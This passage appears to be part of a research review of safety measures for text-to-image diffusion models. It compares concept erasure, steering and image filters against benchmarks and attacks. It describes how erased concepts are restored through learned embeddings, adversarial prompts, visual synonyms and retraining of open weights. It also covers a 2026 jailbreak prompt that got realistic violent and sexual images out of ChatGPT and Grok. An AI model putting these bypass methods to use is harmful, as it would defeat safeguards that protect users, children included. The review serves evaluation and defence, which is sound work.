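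Methods that use sparse autoencoders differ in where they apply them. *Concept Steerers* (2025) works on the text embedding, and *SAeUron* (2025) works on activations inside the denoising network. Acting inside the denoising network seems better suited to content that the prompt only implies, because a feature there may respond to the image as it forms and not only to the words. *Concept Acupuncturist* (2026) also uses sparse autoencoders to erase concepts.

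This kind of steering works only if the chosen features account for nearly everything that can produce the concept. The autoencoder may have split nudity into several features, some active in photographs and others in paintings or sculptures. A researcher who chose features using only photographs could then miss the others. The autoencoder also reconstructs $x$ imperfectly, and steering leaves the part it fails to capture unchanged.

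### How this differs from filtering

A safety filter, such as the image classifier that came with Stable Diffusion, blocks images without changing how the generator makes them. If the filter wrongly flags a harmless image, the user gets nothing, whereas a steered generator might return a slightly altered image.

Steering and erasure can partly fail. An image may have less blood but still be disturbing, or show someone in a bikini when the user is a child and the operator wanted ordinary clothes. A filter's decision is easier to check because the filter either blocks the image or doesn't.

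Developers can combine safety steering with a filter. Schramowski and colleagues recommend adding a filter to the maximum steering setting for sensitive uses, such as services for children. Hugging Face's *Safe Stable Diffusion* documents a public version of Safe Latent Diffusion that can run a separate safety checker on its output. That version is now deprecated, and Hugging Face no longer tests it.

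Schramowski and colleagues found that one public image site was apparently already running Stable Diffusion without its safety checker.

Steering also adds time to every image. Safe Latent Diffusion needs three noise estimates per step, where ordinary guidance needs two. In a comparison by Yoon and colleagues, Safe Latent Diffusion took 9.8 seconds per image at its maximum setting, and SAFREE took about the same. A model edited with ESD took 6.8 seconds per image, after roughly 75 minutes of training.

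### Suppressing a concept or removing it

Gandikota and colleagues describe ESD as permanent and say that users can't circumvent it even with access to the weights. The edit does stay in the model file, but the model may still be able to draw the concept.

ESD's own mathematics shows the difference. Its stated aim is a new distribution over images,

$$P_{\text{new}}(x)\propto\frac{P_{\text{old}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)^{\eta}}$$

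in which any picture that looks like the concept becomes less likely, whatever the prompt. But the training penalises the model's estimates only when the prompt is $c$. The effect on other prompts comes from whatever the edited weights happen to share with them. Editing the layers outside cross-attention spreads the effect further, but the training prompt is the same.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) makes a similar distinction between "guidance based avoidance", which steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, and "destruction based removal", which damages the ability itself. Safe Latent Diffusion belongs to the first kind because it needs the model's knowledge of unsafe images to calculate which way to steer. For this reason, Schramowski and colleagues advise against removing all such images from the training data. SAFREE, Safe-CLIP and sparse autoencoder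 steering also leave the denoising network unchanged. MACE changes the network's weights, but mainly the ones that connect it to the prompt.

Many definitions of successful erasure require only that the model suppress the concept. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Dehghanpour Farashah et al., 2026) defines erasure as complete if no prompt containing the concept's own tokens produces a recognisable image of it. A model could meet that standard and still generate an image of the concept from a description that uses none of those tokens.

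Leaving unsafe images out of the training data comes closer to removal, but it takes a lot of compute and may also fail. Stability AI trained Stable Diffusion 2.0 on data filtered to remove explicit images, which took about 150,000 GPU-hours. Gandikota and colleagues ran 4,703 prompts through it and counted 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 from version 1.4 and 134 from version 1.4 after ESD. ESD, an edit that takes little compute, reduced nudity on these prompts more than filtering the training data did. The counts don't measure how much of the ability to generate nudity remained in either model.

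## Do the safeguards hold when a prompt implies unsafe content without naming it?

Safeguards that look for unsafe wording often fail when the unsafe content appears in the image but not in the prompt's wording. Checks on the finished image catch much more of this content but miss some kinds of harm. ChatGPT has such checks, yet it still produced images with this kind of content in 2026.

A word list can block only the words on it. A text classifier estimates how likely the whole prompt is to be harmful, but it doesn't check the image. The generator fills in what the prompt leaves out, based on its training images. An artist's name can bring in that artist's usual subjects, and a red liquid can come out looking like blood. Generators also tend to mishandle negation, so a prompt that rules out gore may produce it. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in diffusion transformers,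 the design behind many newer generators. Harmful meaning may be weak in the text and enter the image gradually during generation.

### What ordinary users' prompts produced

An early large test was Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), which Schramowski and colleagues published in 2022 together with Safe Latent Diffusion. They searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images for 26 phrases about violence, self-harm, hate and four other kinds of content, then collected the 4,703 user-written prompts behind the closest matches. A text classifier rated only 1.5% of the prompts toxic, and toxicity was weakly related to how often a prompt produced unsafe images.

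Blocking every toxic prompt would therefore have lowered the share of images that classifiers flagged by at most 1.5 percentage points, from 39% with no safeguard. That 39% is not the failure rate for everyday use, because the search favoured prompts whose images already resembled unsafe content.

The table shows the share of images that classifiers flagged without a safeguard, with a negative prompt, and with three settings of Safe Latent Diffusion.

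| Content | No safeguard | Negative prompt | Medium | Strong | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shocking | 52% | 28% | 30% | 20% | 13% |
| Violence | 43% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 14% |
| Hate | 40% | 18% | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Self-harm | 40% | 16% | 16% | 10% | 7% |
| Sexual | 35% | 12% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| Harassment | 34% | 16% | 17% | 13% | 9% |
| Illegal activity | 34% | 14% | 14% | 9% | 6% |
| All | 39% | 18% | 19% | 13% | 9% |

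The medium setting did no better than a negative prompt with the same terms, but the stronger settings did better. Their effect was larger than measured because the classifiers flagged some safe images as unsafe. If the classifiers wrongly flag 9% of safe images and miss no unsafe ones, the true overall rate of unsafe images was about 33% without a safeguard and 4% at the strong setting.

A few prompts are also much worse than the average. Without a safeguard, the worst of 25 prompts can be expected to give unsafe images 96% of the time. The strong setting cut the average rate by two-thirds but lowered this worst-case rate only to 72%. *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) also found that steering greatly reduced unsafe images in several other open models, but some prompts still produced such images often.

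The nationality named in a prompt could by itself make nudity more likely. Schramowski and colleagues wrote prompts that mentioned a nationality and the human body but not nudity, and made 100 images for each of 50 countries. On average, 35% of the images showed nudity, but for Japan over 75% did. Steering at the strong setting lowered the average to about 9% and Japan's rate to about 12%. Countries with high rates before steering still tended to have higher rates afterwards.

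### Descriptions that avoid the name

*Position* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested six generators with ImplicitBench, a set of more than 2,000 prompts in three parts. One part describes landmarks, logos, foods and other symbols without naming them, and another does the same for about 300 celebrities. The largest part consists of user prompts from the same gallery as I2P, excluding any that contained a word from a list of unsafe terms. Some of these may still be fairly explicit, since the list can't include every unsafe term.

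The generators drew the intended symbol from a hint 82% to 89% of the time, but the intended logo only 36% to 61% of the time. Understanding hints is useful to someone who has forgotten the name of a building, and better generators tended to be better at it, so developers can't simply train this ability away.

The same ability let the generators draw real people, especially famous ones, from descriptions. A face-recognition program matched DALL·E's images to photographs less often than Midjourney's or Stable Diffusion's. Yang and colleagues attribute this to OpenAI's stricter privacy rules.

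For unsafe content, they used two detectors, one of which was the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion.

| Generator | Flagged by either detector | Flagged by Stable Diffusion's checker |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 33% | 14% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 30% | 8% |
| SDXL | 31% | 8% |
| Midjourney | 27% | 6% |
| DALL·E 2 | 13% | 7% |
| DALL·E 3 | 18% | 5% |

Yang and colleagues' figures show that DALL·E was safer than Midjourney, although they conclude the opposite. DALL·E 3 was the best at recognising symbols, yet it produced more unsafe images than DALL·E 2. Its better recognition of hints may have contributed, but the two systems also had different safeguards.

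### Volunteers looking for unexpected failures

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) asked the public to find prompts that looked safe but produced unsafe images. For each prompt, volunteers saw up to 12 pictures from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried the system and 88 submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs between them. One person supplied more than a third of the pairs. Five trained raters then judged every pair.

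The volunteers could not identify a particular method for half of their submissions. They attributed 14% to visual resemblance and 11% to combinations of harmless ideas. The words most linked to sexually explicit images were mainly digital art terms, including artists' names. A filter that blocked these words would also block a lot of ordinary artwork.

Volunteers agreed much more about which images were sexually explicit than about which showed stereotypes or bias. Of the 821 images that volunteers labelled sexually explicit, 769 got that label from at least three of the five raters. For stereotypes and bias, only 3 of 407 did. Quaye and colleagues suggest that personal background strongly affects what people see as a stereotype. An automated judge trained on the raters' majority view would hardly ever flag a stereotype.

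### How newer models score

These three test sets date from 2022 to 2024, and most of the generators tested on them have since been replaced, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide a more recent comparison in *AEGIS*, using 300 I2P prompts each for nudity and violence, chosen from those that had produced unsafe images at least half the time. They also tested "visual synonyms", harmless descriptions of things that look like forbidden content. A language model wrote these by replacing the unsafe words in explicit prompts.

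| Generator without a safeguard | I2P, nudity | I2P, violence | Visual synonyms, nudity | Visual synonyms, violence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 45% | 13% | 98% | 65% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33% | 12% | 54% | 51% |
| FLUX.1 | 37% | 13% | 85% | 58% |

FLUX.1, released in 2024, was no safer than Stable Diffusion 2.1, an older model whose developers had filtered explicit images out of its training data.

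The nudity figures are inflated because the detector also counted bare feet, bellies and armpits. These made up 130 of its 252 detections in the images Stable Diffusion 1.4 generated from visual synonyms.

### Where implied and explicit prompts converge

A visual synonym resembles a harmless prompt in its text and an unsafe one in its picture. Huang and colleagues express the first half of this as a condition on three prompts:

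$$\text{sim}(s,h)\;\ge\;\text{sim}(s,u)+m$$

Here $s$ is the visual synonym, $h$ is a harmless prompt with similar wording, $u$ is an explicit prompt, $m$ is a positive margin, and sim is the cosine similarity between two prompts' embeddings. If the synonym describes a red liquid, the harmless prompt might describe the same liquid in blue. The synonym's embedding is closer to the harmless prompt's than to the explicit prompt's, so a safeguard that works on embeddings has little unsafe signal to detect.

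To find where the unsafe meaning enters, the researchers looked inside the attention layers. Each layer has several heads, which compute attention separately and add their results. For every head and denoising step, the researchers measured how closely the head's output matched its output for an "anchor", a prompt that plainly describes the unsafe content. They then used these similarities to train a lasso, a statistical model that sets most of its weights to zero, to distinguish visual synonyms from harmless prompts.

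About 10% of the heads accounted for nearly 70% of the total importance. For the five most important heads, 96 of the 100 strongest matches with the violence anchor came from unsafe prompts, compared with 19 for five random heads. The same heads also responded to explicit prompts, even though the lasso was trained only on visual synonyms. *SafeRoPE* (2026) independently reports that unsafe meaning is concentrated in a limited set of heads in Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, and that combinations of words are especially likely to trigger it.

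Visual synonyms behaved like harmless prompts early in denoising and moved toward explicit prompts only in the middle steps. This may help explain why SAFREE, which alters the prompt embedding only for the first few steps, did much worse on visual synonyms for nudity than on I2P.

The defence, AEGIS, changes the output $v$ of each selected head to

$$v' = v-\alpha\,\omega\,\lVert v\rVert\,\hat a,\qquad \omega=\min\left(1,\max\left(0,\frac{\cos(v,a)}{\beta}\right)\right)$$

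where $a$ is the head's output for the anchor and $\hat a$ is the same vector scaled to length one. The gate $\omega$ is closed when the two outputs have nothing in common and fully open when their similarity reaches $\beta$. For nudity, $\alpha$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.01.

Suppose $v$ has length 1 and a similarity of 0.2 to the anchor. Removing the unsafe part would change its component along the anchor from 0.2 to 0, but AEGIS changes it to −5.8. The threshold is so low that the gate is close to an on/off switch. Two random lists of 1,000 numbers have a similarity above 0.01 about 38% of the time, so harmless images may often receive the full correction in some heads.

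The choice of heads matters for image quality. Applying the correction to random heads also eliminated nearly all unsafe images, but only because it ruined the images overall. With the selected heads, scores on standard measures of image quality and prompt matching stayed close to the unmodified model's.

### How well the defence worked

The table compares AEGIS with older safeguards on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each cell is the attack success rate.

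| Safeguard | I2P, nudity | Visual synonyms, nudity | Visual synonyms, violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 98% | 65% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 24% | 55% | 5% |
| SAFREE | 13% | 44% | 8% |
| Safe-CLIP | 26% | 49% | 5% |
| ESD-u | 39% | 80% | 30% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 18% | 30% | 15% |
| SAeUron | 11% | 70% | – |
| AEGIS | 2% | 3% | 0% |

Every older method in the table let through more visual synonyms than I2P prompts for nudity, although the synonyms also succeeded more often without a safeguard. For violence, three text-based methods cut the success rate to 8% or less, which doesn't fit the claim that such methods can't detect visual synonyms. The test was also small, and the 3% for AEGIS is 3 of 89 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate between about 1% and 9%.

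AEGIS also had an advantage because its developers had selected the heads using 60 similar prompts for each kind of content. When they trained ESD on visual synonyms too, the prompts' success rate in producing nudity fell from 80% to 0%. Huang and colleagues argue that this training harmed ordinary images, but the measured harm for ESD was slight. Much of the improvement may therefore come from having examples of implied prompts, whichever method is used. The comparison needs repeating because two rows for other methods contain identical figures, probably from a copying error.

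On FLUX.1, the researchers had to identify a new set of heads, and the defence was weaker. Visual synonyms for nudity still succeeded 40% of the time, down from 85%, and those for violence succeeded 26% of the time, down from 58%.

AEGIS is also meant to spare harmless look-alikes, such as tomatoes on a chopping board or a shop mannequin. On prompts like these, its images had CLIP scores, which measure how well an image matches its prompt, of 35.3 in the nudity test and 34.8 in the violence test, compared with 33.1 and 33.3 for the unmodified model. These gains may be noise, since each score comes from only five prompts and a safeguard has no obvious reason to make harmless pictures match their prompts better. CLIP score can also miss changes in detail, according to *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026). The example pictures are encouraging,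 but a developer would need hundreds of look-alike prompts to estimate how often AEGIS spoils harmless images.

### An open-ended request to ChatGPT and Grok

A chat system can produce unsafe images even when the prompt doesn't hint at them, because it can choose the subject itself. Mindgard's *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse* describes the British security company's test of a prompt that ChatGPT users were sharing in May 2026. After small changes to the wording, ChatGPT produced realistic images of severe violence and sexual abuse. The prompt named no violent or sexual subject, but it claimed that the usual limits had been lifted, so it was partly an attempt to defeat the safeguards.

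Capital FM's *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*, which carries a BBC report from June 2026, states that the researchers alerted OpenAI in May but received only an automated reply. After the BBC contacted OpenAI, the company said it had added safeguards against this type of prompt. Further small changes to the wording still produced disturbing images.

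Mindgard suspects that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's underlying behaviour. Outsiders can't confirm this, but it would explain why rewording the prompt helped get around the safeguard. Blocking a known prompt doesn't stop the model from depicting the same subject in response to a different one.

The same request produced nudity and gore on Grok, SpaceXAI's chatbot, in a more stylised form. Mindgard reported the problem on 12 June and published it on 14 July. When reporters tried the prompt for Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), Grok repeatedly refused. The researchers replied that repeated attempts could eventually succeed.

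Mindgard, which sells this kind of testing, published no success rates, so its findings show that the safeguards could fail but not how likely they were to fail. BBC journalists saw some of the images and OpenAI responded with new safeguards, which gives the findings some outside support. The published tests predate Images 2.5, the September release, for which OpenAI reports further safeguards.

### Can checking the finished image close the gap?

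If the problem appears only in the image, the natural solution is to check the image. *Adversarial Nibbler* provides the best evidence for this, because Quaye and colleagues ran safety classifiers on both the prompts and the images. The image classifiers flagged 86% of the images that human raters judged unsafe, while the text classifiers flagged the prompts behind only about 20% of them.

A better text classifier could narrow that gap but probably not close it. About 44% of the unsafe images came from prompts that trained raters considered safe, even though they judged the prompt and the image in the same task. The comparison puts text classifiers at a disadvantage because the volunteers were looking for safe-sounding prompts, but those prompts are also the ones that most need an image check.

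The result depends on having good image classifiers. Quaye and colleagues used seven proprietary ones together. In ImplicitBench, Stable Diffusion's own checker flagged fewer than half of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images that at least one of the two detectors flagged, and fewer than a quarter of the Midjourney images that at least one of them flagged. Earlier research found that this checker blocked sexual content but not violence or gore. Yang and colleagues add that checkers can miss a small unsafe area near the edge of a picture.

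ChatGPT's failure shows that even a commercial system with several layers of safeguards can let such images through. OpenAI already had a final check on finished images in April 2026, before the tests began. Nobody outside the company knows how many images that check blocked, so outsiders can't tell whether it usually worked and missed a few, or rarely recognised this kind of content.

Some harms are also hard to judge from the picture alone. A nudity detector won't flag an ordinary portrait that shows a real politician in an invented scene, and the raters rarely agreed on what counted as a stereotype. A filter that checks only the image may also block harmless pictures, such as one of spilled paint that looks like blood. In *Adversarial Nibbler*, the image classifiers flagged 13% of the pictures that raters considered safe, although these were unusually difficult cases.

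There is therefore good evidence for using image checks to catch nudity and visible gore in a service that the developer controls. They offer much less protection in open models, because users can remove both the checker and AEGIS. Developers who edit the weights instead have a reason to include implied prompts in training, since ESD improved after training on visual synonyms.

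## Do the safeguards hold against prompts designed to defeat them?

Safety steering and the older erasure methods often fail against adversarial prompts. Filters that check the prompt and the finished image stop most of them, but only while the developer controls the software.

### Why erased concepts come back

After developers erase the concept "cat" from a model, it usually responds to a request for a cat with a good picture of something else. This doesn't prove that the model can no longer draw cats. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* points out that a model also produces a coherent picture from a string of random letters, so erasure may only have made the word "cat" as meaningless as those letters.

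The arithmetic of cross-attention shows how the ability can survive. Before the edit, a matrix $W$ turns the embedding $c$ of "cat" into a signal $Wc$, from which the rest of the network draws a cat. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) replaces $W$ with $W'$, so that "cat" sends a different signal. But if $W'$ is invertible, some other embedding $e$ sends the old one:

$$W'e = Wc$$

Suppose that "cat" is $(1, 0)$, that the original matrix leaves embeddings unchanged, and that the edit moves "cat" to $(0.6, 0.8)$ while preserving $(0, 1)$. The edited matrix then maps the embedding $(1.67, -1.33)$ to $(1, 0)$, and the model draws a cat. A real generator has many such matrices, and the same embedding has to work for all of them, so the match is only approximate, and the embedding may not correspond to any real word.

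*Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Pham, Marshall and colleagues, 2023) found that seven erasure methods worked when the prompt named the concept, but specially learned embeddings could get around all seven.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* reported a wider set of tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in 2025, using ten objects and three artists' styles. The table shows how often a classifier recognised the erased concept. A learned embedding is a list of numbers fitted to example pictures, while UnlearnDiffAtk searches for a prompt made of real word fragments. In the "started image" test, the edited model finishes a picture that the original model began. The "extra noise" test makes generation more random. The last column shows how often the classifier recognised other concepts, which the edit should have left alone.

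| Method | Concept named | Learned embedding | UnlearnDiffAtk | Started image | Extra noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 27% | 43% | 22% | 75% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 21% | 38% | 31% | 71% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 17% | 33% | 28% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 7% | 37% | 13% | 72% |
| Task vector | 2% | 6% | 10% | 2% | 11% | 60% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 53% |
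| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 7% | 1% | 3% | 52% |

RECE extends UCE by repeatedly finding embeddings that would restore the concept and editing those too. UnlearnDiffAtk brought the concept back only 7% of the time, but a learned embedding did so 58% of the time.

The learned-embedding results don't prove that the knowledge survived, because the same technique can teach a generator subjects it has never seen, so some of the information may come from the example pictures. The partly completed image also contains traces of the concept. However, these aids alone are not enough, since the model trained with gradient ascent to make pictures of the concept less likely almost never drew it even with them, though its general loss of ability may partly explain that result. The extra-noise test needs no example picture and still recovered the concept in 22% to 31% of cases for UCE and the two versions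 of ESD. Those figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers ran the test several times and kept the image closest to the concept.

The three methods that resisted best also did the most damage to other concepts, but this trade-off may be avoidable. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) reports that its own method had recovery rates of 9% on started images and 7% with extra noise, with 81% accuracy on other concepts.

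In *M-ErasureBench*, Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) erased ten everyday objects from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often each one reappeared. They compared attacks made with and without access to the edited model's weights. Of the three erasure methods they tested, only Receler trains against adversarial prompts.

| Input | Needs the erased weights? | ESD | UCE | Receler |
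|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt naming the object | No | 26% | 18% | 15% |
| Adversarial prompt (Ring-A-Bell) | No | 67% | 37% | 15% |
| Embedding learned on the original model | No | 41% | 36% | 12% |
| Embedding learned on the erased model | Yes | 91% | 90% | 56% |
| Noise recovered from a picture, original model | No | 57% | 95% | 79% |
| Noise recovered from a picture, erased model | Yes | 93% | 95% | 94% |

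Some erasures were incomplete even without an attack. After ESD was used to erase cars, prompts that named a car still produced one 59% of the time.

Receler's training protected it against adversarial prompts but not against the last two inputs. In those tests, the model had no prompt and started from noise calculated from a picture of the object, so it was largely rebuilding a picture the attacker already had. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether the model retained the concept. The failure matters more for image editors, where a user can upload a picture of the forbidden thing and ask for changes. Weng and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly disrupt the link between text and image and don't fully remove the concept.

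### What access each test needs

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) separates attacks that need the diffusion model from those that need only CLIP. Other attacks need only the ability to submit prompts and see the results.

P4D and UnlearnDiffAtk need access to the erased model's weights. They represent a worst case for a hosted service, since customers can't see the weights, but anyone can run these attacks on a model whose weights are public. Ring-A-Bell needs only a public text encoder to produce prompts that evoke a concept without naming it, so an attacker can prepare them without using the target model.

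Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026) report many of the recent success rates in *TEA*, a paper on their own defence of the same name. TEA retrains the text encoder until a classifier can't distinguish unsafe prompts from safe ones. They compared it with ten earlier methods on nudity and six on celebrities.

| Test | Access | Aim | Success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnlearnDiffAtk | Weights of the erased model | Find a prompt that restores the concept | 4–27% for objects and styles, 4–92% for celebrities |
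| P4D | Weights of the erased model | Find prompts that make it behave like the original | 1–71% for nudity, with ready-made prompts |
| Ring-A-Bell | A public text encoder | Find prompts that imply the concept | 0–97% for nudity |
| SneakyPrompt, DACA, PGJ | Queries only | Get unsafe images past filters | 1–8% against filtered, unedited models |

The ranges are wide because they cover everything from weak steering to methods built to resist attack. The last row comes from a benchmark of filters and isn't comparable with the others.

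Tests with the same name can give the attacker different access to the model. Farashah and colleagues treat P4D as a test without model access because they reuse a fixed list of prompts that others had found. Searching for new prompts against each model would be a harder test. They also run Ring-A-Bell in two versions, one of which uses the model's weights.

### Erasure methods under Ring-A-Bell

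In a 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues ran Ring-A-Bell against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and five safeguards. Their own method, NLCE, suppresses a concept only where it appears in the picture and tries to protect similar concepts, such as other breeds of dog. The table also includes two measures of harm to similar concepts: how often a classifier still recognised a second celebrity pictured with the erased one, averaged over three erasures, and how often it recognised the remaining dog breeds after the researchers had erased ten.

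| Safeguard | Ring-A-Bell success | Second celebrity recognised | Other dog breeds recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | – | 100% |
| ESD-u | 70% | 26% | 27% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 66% | 93% | 64% |
| UCE | 33% | 58% | 10% |
| NLCE | 30% | 95% | 92% |
| RECE | 13% | 30% | 20% |

RECE resisted the attack best but made many other people and dogs unrecognisable. Shi and colleagues call its advantage slight, although the attack succeeded less than half as often against RECE as against NLCE. NLCE did less damage to other people and dogs, but the ten erased breeds still appeared in 27% of its images, compared with 2% under RECE.

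Robustness does not always cause this damage. ESD-u was the least robust of the five but did about as much harm as RECE, and UCE left even fewer dog breeds intact. When the researchers erased only one breed or flower, RECE preserved the others better than UCE did in all four cases.

The Ring-A-Bell results come from models with nudity erased, while the harm appeared in models with celebrities or dogs erased. For nudity, the only measure of harm was how well ordinary images matched their captions, and RECE scored 29.4 to NLCE's 29.7. The comparison therefore doesn't show that RECE's resistance to nudity prompts required much damage to other images.

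### Why a low score on one test says little about another

Each test uses a different approach to make the model generate the removed concept, and an edit may block one but not another. Farashah and colleagues tested the methods below on nudity with three fixed sets of prompts. MMA is another published attack.

| Safeguard on Stable Diffusion 1.4 | MMA | Ring-A-Bell | P4D |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 98% | 86% |
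| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 87% | 97% | 63% |
| Safe-CLIP | 52% | 65% | 50% |
| SAFREE | 41% | 77% | 49% |
| UCE | 76% | 22% | 33% |
| ESD | 46% | 26% | 26% |
| GLoCE | 4% | 0% | 6% |

UCE looks much safer than SAFREE under Ring-A-Bell and much less safe under MMA. Averaged over the three tests, attacks succeed 43% of the time against UCE and 56% against SAFREE. But an attacker who can choose the most effective set of prompts for each model would succeed about 76% of the time against either.

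The gap can be even larger when one test uses the weights more fully. With ten celebrities erased by ESD, UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded 92% of the time and Ring-A-Bell 16%. GLoCE, which adds a small switchable module for each erased concept, looks nearly unbeatable on nudity in the table, yet UnlearnDiffAtk recovered its erased celebrities 38% of the time. (That test used only 50 images, so TEA's 4% is two images and the 6% of its nearest rivals is three.)

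Safeguards can rank differently under the same attack from one paper to the next. In the neighbour-aware comparison, Ring-A-Bell got past Safe Latent Diffusion 66% of the time and ESD 70%. In the TEA paper, which shares three authors with the first, the rates were 97% and 26%. The percentages are consistent with 142 prompts in the first paper and 107 in the second, and the two may also have used different versions of ESD. A developer who quotes only "26% under Ring-A-Bell" therefore omits details, such as the prompt set and the ESD version, that could change the result almost threefold.

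The measured rate of unsafe images depends just as much on which program judges them. Farashah and colleagues moved their text encoders to FLUX.1 and had two programs label the same images. For the unprotected model under MMA, NudeNet, which detects body parts, flagged 67.9% of images, while LlavaGuard, a vision-language model trained on safety rules, flagged 11.5%. Some of NudeNet's detections were false alarms about the shoulders or midriffs of clothed people. LlavaGuard, by contrast, caught only 45% of the unsafe images in a separate test on AI-generated images, and wrongly flagged 4% of the safe ones. If those error rates applied here, about 18% of the images would be unsafe, still far below NudeNet's figure.

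Testing a newer model with older adversarial prompts can make it look safer than it is. The three sets of prompts succeeded 86% to 98% of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4, but only 38% to 47% of the time on unprotected Stable Diffusion 3.5. Some of that drop may be because the prompts were found with older models and encoders and don't work as well on the newer one.

### Filters around the model

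Most erasure tests leave out the filters that a commercial service would have. In *JailbreakDiffBench*, Jin, Weng and colleagues (2025) instead tested filters around models with unedited weights.

They collected 10,000 harmless prompts written by real users, 3,750 unsafe ones and 2,000 adversarial ones from MMA. The unsafe prompts came from a pool of 8,797, which annotators relabelled by hand and sorted into nine kinds of harm, including copyright infringement and disinformation. The annotators judged 37% of that pool to be safe or irrelevant.

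The pool included all 4,703 prompts from I2P. Annotators put 2.6% of these in the sexual category, compared with 17.7% in the original labels. They put 35% under copyright, a category I2P didn't have. Jin and colleagues see this as a fault in I2P. It is a fault for testing text filters, but I2P's creators chose prompts for the images they lead to rather than for their wording.

The researchers tested image filters on 6,000 safe and 5,439 unsafe pictures from ten generators, again labelled by people. The table shows how many unsafe items each filter caught and how many safe ones it wrongly flagged.

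| Filter | Unsafe items caught | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **Prompts** | | |
| Word list | 16% | 2% |
| Azure | 32% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI moderation | 44% | 0.1% |
| Google | 76% | 10% |
| GPT-4o-mini, shown examples | 77% | 7% |
| GPT-4o | 91% | 55% |
| **Images** | | |
| OpenAI moderation | 4% | 0.3% |
| Azure | 21% | 0.1% |
| Q16 | 41% | 6% |
| LlavaGuard | 45% | 4% |
| Multihead Detector | 54% | 4% |
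| GPT-4o | 86% | 3% |

GPT-4o-mini with examples was the most accurate prompt filter overall, at 87%. GPT-4o caught more harmful prompts but would have blocked over half of the harmless ones. GPT-4o was clearly the best on images. These are 2025 results for general-purpose tools, some of which don't try to cover every category in the benchmark.

Adversarial prompts were often easier to catch than ordinary unsafe ones, because MMA's prompts contain odd strings of characters. GPT-4o-mini, given no examples, flagged 84% of ordinary unsafe prompts and 98.5% of MMA's. It flagged 88% of MMA's prompts when the non-words were removed.

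They then ran five attacks against seven open generators, with GPT-4o-mini checking prompts and Multihead Detector checking images. The 400 starting prompts covered every kind of harm except copyright. GPT-4o judged the results, and people checked its verdicts. The figures below are averages over the seven generators.

| Attack | Got past both filters | Produced a harmful image, confirmed by people |
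|---|---|---|
| SneakyPrompt | 8% | 7.5% |
| DACA | 56% | 6.1% |
| MMA | 5% | 4.6% |
| PGJ | 51% | 3.5% |
| Ring-A-Bell | 0.6% | 0.3% |

Getting past the filters is a poor measure of an attack's success. More than half of DACA's and PGJ's prompts got through, but nearly all of them produced harmless pictures, presumably because the rewording had also removed the unsafe content. Ring-A-Bell, which succeeded against unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 at least 83% of the time in the erasure studies, almost never worked here. Jin and colleagues attribute this to the random fragments in its prompts, which a language model easily detects.

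They also describe Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL as more vulnerable than newer generators, but their figures don't support this. Averaged over the five attacks, the confirmed success rate ranged only from 3.8% to 5.0% across the seven models, and SDXL had the lowest.

The confirmed rates may be a little low. Human checking never raised a score in any of the 35 combinations of model and attack, which suggests that people reviewed only the images GPT-4o had flagged, and GPT-4o missed 14% of unsafe pictures in the image-filter test. However, the image filter used here was mediocre, and a service with a better one should let fewer unsafe images through. Even a 7.5% success rate matters for a service with millions of users, since an attacker can share any prompt that works.

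### When the attacker holds the weights

All these results assume that the attacker leaves the model as it is. Someone who has downloaded the weights can remove the filters and steering, and can retrain the model. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few images revived erased concepts. We would expect this if erasure mainly breaks the link between the word and the picture, because relearning that link should take far fewer examples than learning to draw the thing from scratch.

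Farashah and colleagues exclude such attackers and leave resistance to retraining for future work. Retraining may not be necessary to defeat their method, because a person with the files could put the original text encoder back, as with Safe-CLIP. The average success rate of about 1% against TEA under the three prompt sets applies to users who can't or don't restore that encoder.

Nearly all the erasure tests also use Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose unedited weights are already public. An attacker who wants nudity from that model has no reason to defeat an erased copy. Erasure could be more effective for a new model if the developer applies it before the first release, because outsiders would have no original to use instead or to help them prepare an attack.

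A developer who releases open weights therefore needs to know whether a prompt can restore the concept, and how much data, skill and computing time it takes to restore it by retraining. A low attack success rate still has some value, because many people who download a model will prompt it but never retrain it. But one person can retrain the model and publish the result, and everyone else can then use that version without an attack.

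## What makes a safety intervention more robust, and what does that cost?

The most robust safety edits cut the success rate of standard adversarial prompts from about two-thirds to around 1%. Most of them also make the generator worse at following harmless prompts, and much of that loss doesn't show up in the usual quality scores.

### Training against an attacker

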